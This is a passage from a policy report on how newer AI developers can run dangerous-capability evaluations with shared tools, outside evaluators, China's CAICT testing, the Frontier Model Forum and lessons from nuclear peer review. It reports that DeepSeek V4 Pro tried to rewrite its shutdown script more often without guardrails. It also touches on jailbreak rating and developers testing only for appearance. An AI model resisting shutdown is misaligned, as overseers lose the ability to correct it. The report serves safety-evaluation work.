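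The speed of a response also depends on what the company had to produce. xAI needed six weeks to publish a card and a framework, and neither required it to build a better model. Chinese regulators test a chatbot's answers before the public can use it, so a company can't satisfy them with documents alone. The Hangzhou company that failed its first attempt had to spend months improving its system. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento don't examine a model before its launch, so a developer that writes good documents but tests poorly can meet much of what the transparency laws require, at least until an outsider tests the model and compares the results with its card.

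## What shared tools, outside evaluators and training can supply

Two universities and at least six security teams helped Zhipu measure how well GLM-5.3 could hack. This suggests that a company can get much of what it needs for a dangerous-capability evaluation from outside, but not everything. Some of the work depends on knowing the particular model, and someone inside the company has to act on the result.

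### The parts of an evaluation

| Input | Can others share it? | Possible suppliers | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-running software | Yes, for free | Governments, non-profits | Connect its model and check that the isolation holds |
| Tasks | Mostly | Governments, non-profits, universities | Pick tasks that fit its threat model and replace stale ones |
| Grading | Mostly | Makers of test software | Check a sample of the grades by hand |
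| Elicitation skill | Partly, through training or joint work | Experienced evaluators | Find out what works on this model |
| Hazardous knowledge | Only with vetted people | Government laboratories, biosecurity groups | Find someone who can interpret the results |
| Computing power | Yes, for money | Cloud companies | Pay for it or take it from other work |
| Thresholds | As examples to copy | Industry bodies, research groups | Decide how much risk it will accept |
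| Authority to delay a release | No, unless a law gives it to a regulator | Governments | Give someone the power and accept the decision |

Test-running software sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools on an isolated machine, records each step and scores the result. The British AI Security Institute released its own software, Inspect, in May 2024, and a companion collection now offers more than 200 ready-made tests. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. The playbook itself, published in 2026, covers the setup around the software, such as how to contain risky tests and run the largest open-weight models.

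Grading is simple when a computer can check the result, such as whether the model took control of a machine, but it is harder to judge whether a model was deceptive in a long conversation. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has one AI model play the user and simulate the environment, including its tools, while another model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. A developer can start using these soon after downloading the tool, but its staff still need to read some of the conversations because the grading model may make the same mistake every time.

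Public tasks lose their value as models learn to recognise them. Anthropic created an add-on for Petri's third version that runs the tests with the same instructions and software the model has in real use. Outsiders often don't have these, so the developer is best placed to make its own tests realistic.

Start-ups most need help with biology, because their engineers can't improvise the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The biosecurity group SecureBio developed it with money from a $12 million fund set up by leading AI companies and philanthropists. The questions are available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics. They are closer to real laboratory work than the multiple-choice questions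 that Agarwal put to Kimi K3, but a developer still needs a specialist to explain what a high score means.

Some knowledge is too dangerous to share. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers can learn the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company in Hangzhou or Paris can hardly request a top-secret test, and the filter wouldn't prevent misuse of downloaded weights.

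Elicitation is hard to teach in writing because so much of it is learned through practice. A guide can tell testers to give the model more attempts or better tools, but experienced testers also notice when a low score looks wrong. The best training is probably to run one evaluation on the lab's own model alongside people who have run several. Engineers at fast followers already know how to get high scores on ordinary benchmarks, which would help them more with cyberattack tests than with biology.

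Developers can copy thresholds from published examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives guidance on setting them for biology, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve developers with published frameworks. But a developer that releases its model weights shouldn't copy a threshold unchanged from one that doesn't, because the threshold may depend on filters being in place.

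No outsider can give a safety team the authority to delay a release, and the team may lack it even at a rich company. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under China's industry ministry, reports in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI safety at large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff in other departments. This may partly explain why Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu published fewer safety results than the start-ups. More software wouldn't give safety teams this authority, but a chief executive could do so by making a test result a condition of every launch.

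### Who uses the shared resources

Newer developers have left few public traces of using these resources.

| Resource | Documented users | Newer developers and fast followers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Apollo Research, METR, government bodies, Shanghai AI Lab | None named |
| Petri | Anthropic, the British institute | None named |
| METR's public methods | A Chinese company that trains agents | One, unnamed |
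| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members | Meta |
| Framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Both organisations | Zhipu, as co-writer of a companion guide |
| CAICT's tests | Companies whose models it tests | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu |
| Test agreements with CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | xAI |

The table probably understates private use, since anyone can download Inspect or Petri without telling their developers, and a company that publishes no test results has no reason to mention its test software. Still, the British institute and Anthropic both listed users to show that their tools were popular, and would presumably have named DeepSeek or Mistral if they had known that either was a user.

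Unfamiliarity with the tools doesn't explain the gap well. In January 2026, CAICT described Inspect, METR's evaluations and the Frontier Model Forum to Chinese readers in a report that acknowledges help from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Shanghai AI Lab had already used Inspect by the summer of 2025, so the software works for a Chinese lab testing Chinese models.

Nationality doesn't explain who falls behind either. The three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and all three could have downloaded the same free tools. Mistral's leaders have at times dismissed the risks, and xAI's Elon Musk says safety is everyone's job, but neither attitude gives an engineer a reason to spend three weeks learning to use Inspect.

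An outside evaluation can help a fast-follower or newer developer more than a tool can, because it gives the company's leaders a result about their own model, and a public result is hard for them to ignore. The British and American findings on K3 may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to curb its next model's hacking ability, though Moonshot's own measurements may have mattered more.

#### A club for companies that already test

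The Frontier Model Forum has the closest thing to a training programme for developers, but only its members get the most useful parts. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new abilities. The forum also brings their staff together with biosecurity specialists every two months to discuss tests and thresholds.

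To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it already publishes guidelines for evaluating risks, supports outside evaluations, and runs safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. A start-up that still wants to learn how to do these things doesn't qualify. The rule makes sense because members won't describe an unrepaired weakness to a company they don't trust, but it means that the developers with the largest gaps get only the public guidance.

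Some of that guidance is useful to anyone. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for comparing jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Testers score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A developer with two engineers free for repairs could use the scale to choose which jailbreak to fix first. Outsiders can comment on it until 21 December, so a newer developer can take part without joining the forum. The forum's revenue was only $3 million in its 2025 financial year, too little to train a dozen companies even if its members had wanted to.

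#### What Zhipu helped to write

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their risk management framework in July 2025 and have since revised it. It defines red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer needs stronger protections. These lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

In November 2026 Concordia and Zhipu added a companion guide for open-weight models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Three of its eight contributors work at Zhipu. The guide identifies steps in the original framework that rely on the developer keeping control, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a model, and adapts them for weights that anyone can download. It concludes that a developer of open weights should set more cautious triggers before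 release.

This is the best-documented case of a fast follower taking part in shared safety work. It also conflicts with Zhipu's decision in August to release GLM-5.3's weights after a delay of only two weeks. Zhipu's staff may have learned from that release, or those who worked on the guide may have had no say in the decision. An industry-wide guide does not by itself commit Zhipu to anything, and the company's next release will be better evidence of whether it uses the guide.

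Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their guide because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. In Concordia's own test, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script much more often without the provider's guardrails, which is some evidence that open weights do increase the risk. A developer that followed only the guide might skip tests for loss of control, the area in which Chinese models have improved least.

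#### Evaluators by agreement

xAI has agreed to let CAISI evaluate its advanced models, which gives it access to the largest group of model testers in the US government. The arrangement is voluntary, and CAISI can't stop a release. It could fill much of the gap left by xAI's departed safety staff, provided that xAI submits its models early enough and someone there acts on what CAISI finds.

Europe's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter, as xAI and Mistral did, to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparable to a safe one, or if it can't find an evaluator after a reasonable effort.

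The first exception accepts a version of the argument that followers can rely on the leaders' tests. Kimi K3's weak cyberattack results, despite its high general scores, suggest that regulators should ask for proof in each area of risk. The second exception is fair while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards a company that starts looking for one only a week before launch. Training more evaluators would make that exception harder to claim, even if they never work for a developer.

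### CAICT's tests in China

CAICT runs the Chinese testing programme with the most regular updates. It launched its benchmark in April 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body behind the Chinese safety pledges, with help from more than 30 organisations. By CAICT's count, the test set has over a million items and uses more than 20 attack methods. For the 2026 round, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and then it issues certificates and announces results.

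The first version included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the results published in the early 2025 update covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. All fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination test made such statements more than 10% of the time.

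In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for another set of 15 models, this time for the safety of their coding. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT's coding tests use more than 15,000 items made from pieces of real open-source software. They cover nine programming languages and combine malicious requests with 13 ways of disguising them. A bad rating therefore suggests that a model is easy to talk into writing harmful code, but not that the code would break into anything. This makes the tests closer to a check of safeguards than to a dangerous-capability evaluation. They are still useful, and 11 of the 15 models did badly enough to get a medium or high rating.

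#### What anonymous results do

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT anonymised most of its results. Readers knew which three companies had made the models but apparently not which models were the two high-risk ones. If CAICT had handed out those two ratings at random, the chance that at least one went to a company with *k* of the 15 models would be:

1 − [(15 − *k*)(14 − *k*)] ÷ (15 × 14)

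The figures are 86% for Alibaba, 48% for Zhipu and 26% for DeepSeek. A bank choosing between Zhipu and DeepSeek would learn very little from them. Zhipu would lose few customers over a bad model and gain few by fixing it.

Anonymity has advantages too. Companies are more willing to register if a bad result won't appear in the newspapers, and a developer that learns privately that its model is high-risk can still repair it. Private results may be enough for a company that lacks only expertise, and they may change the mind of one that expected no problems. But they give a company that tests only for public credit almost no reason to improve.

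Certificates create a different problem, because a company can advertise a pass and keep quiet about a failure. Customers should be suspicious of a company without a certificate only if they expect every company to apply. CAICT could keep most of the benefit of anonymity by giving developers a few months to fix a model, then publishing the model's name and its scores from before and after that period. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to repair a flaw before publishing it.

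#### The 2026 expansion

In February 2026, CAICT extended its benchmark to cover severe risks, agents and models used in particular industries. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT's testing plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. CAICT's first results were for agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse dangerous tasks.

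Meanwhile, another centre under the same ministry began recruiting companies for a separate benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. China's content-safety standard has the same number of risks and categories, so the two lists are probably much the same. Companies may well prefer a second content test to CAICT's questions about deception, because they already know how to pass a content test.

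Besides registering models, Alibaba has helped write a safety benchmark. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a set of short factual questions about safety topics, has twelve authors, of whom nine work at Alibaba and two at CAICT. Staff learn about testing by writing a test, and Alibaba could also help write a benchmark on cyberattacks. But Alibaba would know the questions in any official test it helped write, so CAICT would need a private set to grade Alibaba's models.

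By July 2025, 18 companies had published descriptions of their safety practices under the Chinese pledges. CAICT counted 43 practices in all, including ways of organising safety teams and red teaming. That month, CAICT said it would work with the companies to check their practices through tests, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Such checks would guard against testing for show, because they could reveal that a model's safeguards are easy to break even when the company describes an impressive red team.

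*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all evaluate models, sometimes for severe risks, but that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Outsiders could judge CAICT's tests if it published a sample of test items and reported how much effort it put into elicitation.

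### A 300-person lab before and after

An imaginary lab with 300 employees is about to release the weights of its best model and has never run a dangerous-capability evaluation. The table compares building everything itself with using Inspect, public tasks, Petri and an outside biology group. All the figures are assumptions.

| Step | Staff-weeks, own tools | Staff-weeks, shared tools |
|---|---|---|
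| Threat model and thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Test-running software and isolation | 20 | 3 |
| Cyberattack and safeguard tasks | 24 | 4 |
| Grading | 8 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 8 | 8 |
| A version of the model that doesn't refuse | 2 | 2 |
| Final runs and reading the records | 4 | 4 |
| Biology tests | 30 | 10 |
| Release decision and system card | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 104 | 39 |

The 20 weeks for software are based on Apollo's remark that some of Inspect's features would have taken months to build. With shared tools, the steps from software to final runs, excluding biology, take 24 staff-weeks, so four engineers could finish the basic evaluation in six weeks. Learning the tools may take longer than the table shows. If one engineer spent twelve weeks on Inspect, about as long as Apollo's trial, the total would rise to 48 staff-weeks, still less than half of what the lab would need alone.

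The tools save 65 staff-weeks, or about $375,000 if an employee costs $300,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Even the full 104 staff-weeks are less than 1% of a year's work for 300 people. A shortage of tools can therefore delay a lab's first evaluation, but it isn't a good reason for a lab to release models for two years without one.

Saving time is a better reason to want the tools. Without them, four engineers would need about 16 weeks for the work outside biology, longer than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public models. A lab that started this work only when its model was ready would fall twice as far behind. With the tools, the work would take six weeks, and most of it could happen during training. The tools save the most time at the first release, since a lab that had built its own software could reuse it for the next one.

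Elicitation, the model version without refusals, the final runs and the decision take 16 staff-weeks in both columns, which is 15% of the work without shared tools and 41% with them. A lab in a hurry will be tempted to cut these steps because they are now the largest part of the work. It could run 200 ready-made tests once with plain prompts, publish the scores in a system card and learn little about what its model can do. Shared tools reduce the work of testing for show even more than the work of good testing.

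Now suppose the lab puts the model online and promises to release the weights 30 days later. An outside team as fast as CAISI, which needed 22 days for GLM-5.2, reports that the model can take over ordinary company networks. The lab has eight days left, and Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro suggests that retraining would take far longer. The lab can break its promise to users and hold back the weights, or release them and hope that few people misuse them. The outside team has given an accurate warning in time, but the outcome depends on whether the person in charge is willing to delay the release.

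### How nuclear operators review each other

The nuclear industry has helped weaker operators for more than forty years. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979 the American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make sure they learned from each other.

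INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them on loan from other utilities, to each plant every two years or so. They watch people work, compare the plant with the best ones and tell the utility's chief executive what to fix. Weak plants can get extra visits, advice and help with training. INPO also sends reports of mishaps to every operator. With a similar shared list of jailbreaks, DeepSeek would have known about the one that still worked on V4 Pro.

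American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but every plant belonged to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and changes in the electricity market made reliable plants more profitable.

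INPO had much more influence over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the plant was shut and earning nothing. It had criticised the plant's management for years without enough effect. In 1987 the government regulator shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. The Soviet Union took part, and staff from Soviet-designed plants visited Western ones to see how they worked. The evidence of WANO's effect is weaker. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when a tsunami destroyed the cooling systems of three reactors there in 2011. WANO's reviews had focused more on how people ran plants than on plant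 design, so it later widened the reviews and made them more frequent.

INPO doesn't publish its ratings, so secrecy alone needn't make a programme like CAICT's ineffective. INPO does share them with the industry's chief executives, and the utilities' own insurer considers them when setting premiums. A bad rating therefore raises a company's premiums and loses its leader some respect. CAICT could copy part of this by presenting the companies' results by name at a closed meeting of their chief executives.

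Other conditions would be harder to copy. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so they could lend an engineer to a weaker company without losing customers, whereas Moonshot and Zhipu compete for the same programmers as customers. Utilities also knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, but an American AI company might gain if a disaster led to a ban on Chinese models. Reactors also change slowly enough for evaluators to visit every two years, while a fast follower may release several generations of models in that time.

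The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Frontier Model Forum differ in whom they admit, and AI companies could remove this difference more easily than the others. INPO took in every American nuclear operator, including the bad ones, because they were the danger. The Forum admits companies that already meet its standards. It could add a second kind of membership that gives newer developers training and reviews, but no access to weaknesses that other companies haven't fixed.

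### Help between the United States and China

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) brought together reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War. AI evaluators face a problem that those operators mostly avoided, because testing for a dangerous ability can itself reveal dangerous knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates the risk of passing on sensitive knowledge as moderate when rivals work together on tests for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the paper, such work is likely to add very little to general AI progress, because developers already put much more effort into making their models more capable.

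That seems right for biology questions that a model only has to answer. It is less convincing for automatically graded cyberattack tasks, because a developer can train on them, much as Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. Evaluators could share the software and old tasks freely but keep new tasks on their own machines and report only the scores.

Governments also create obstacles. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the foreign organisations it names. The listing doesn't forbid researchers to talk, but AI Frontiers notes that its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American evaluator who isn't sure whether explaining a test counts as transferring technology probably won't explain it. The June 2026 executive order also calls for a secret test of advanced hacking ability, which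 American officials could hardly share with a Chinese lab.

Asia Society argues that the two governments' talks on AI safety are also hampered because, in both countries, the people who know how to test models mostly lack the authority to make agreements, and those with authority can't judge the tests. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest to begin with, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons, although the hazardous knowledge involved makes sharing difficult.

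These obstacles matter less for the help that Chinese developers need first. They can download Inspect, hire Concordia and work with Shanghai AI Lab without permission from the US government. Sanctions explain the missing biology tests better than they explain the lack of a simple cyberattack test.

Open weights also make it unusually easy for countries to check each other's evaluations. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, which would require each side to trust that the other tested properly. The British institute and Shanghai AI Lab both know Inspect, so they could download the same Chinese model, run the same tests separately and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason without either country handing over a private model.
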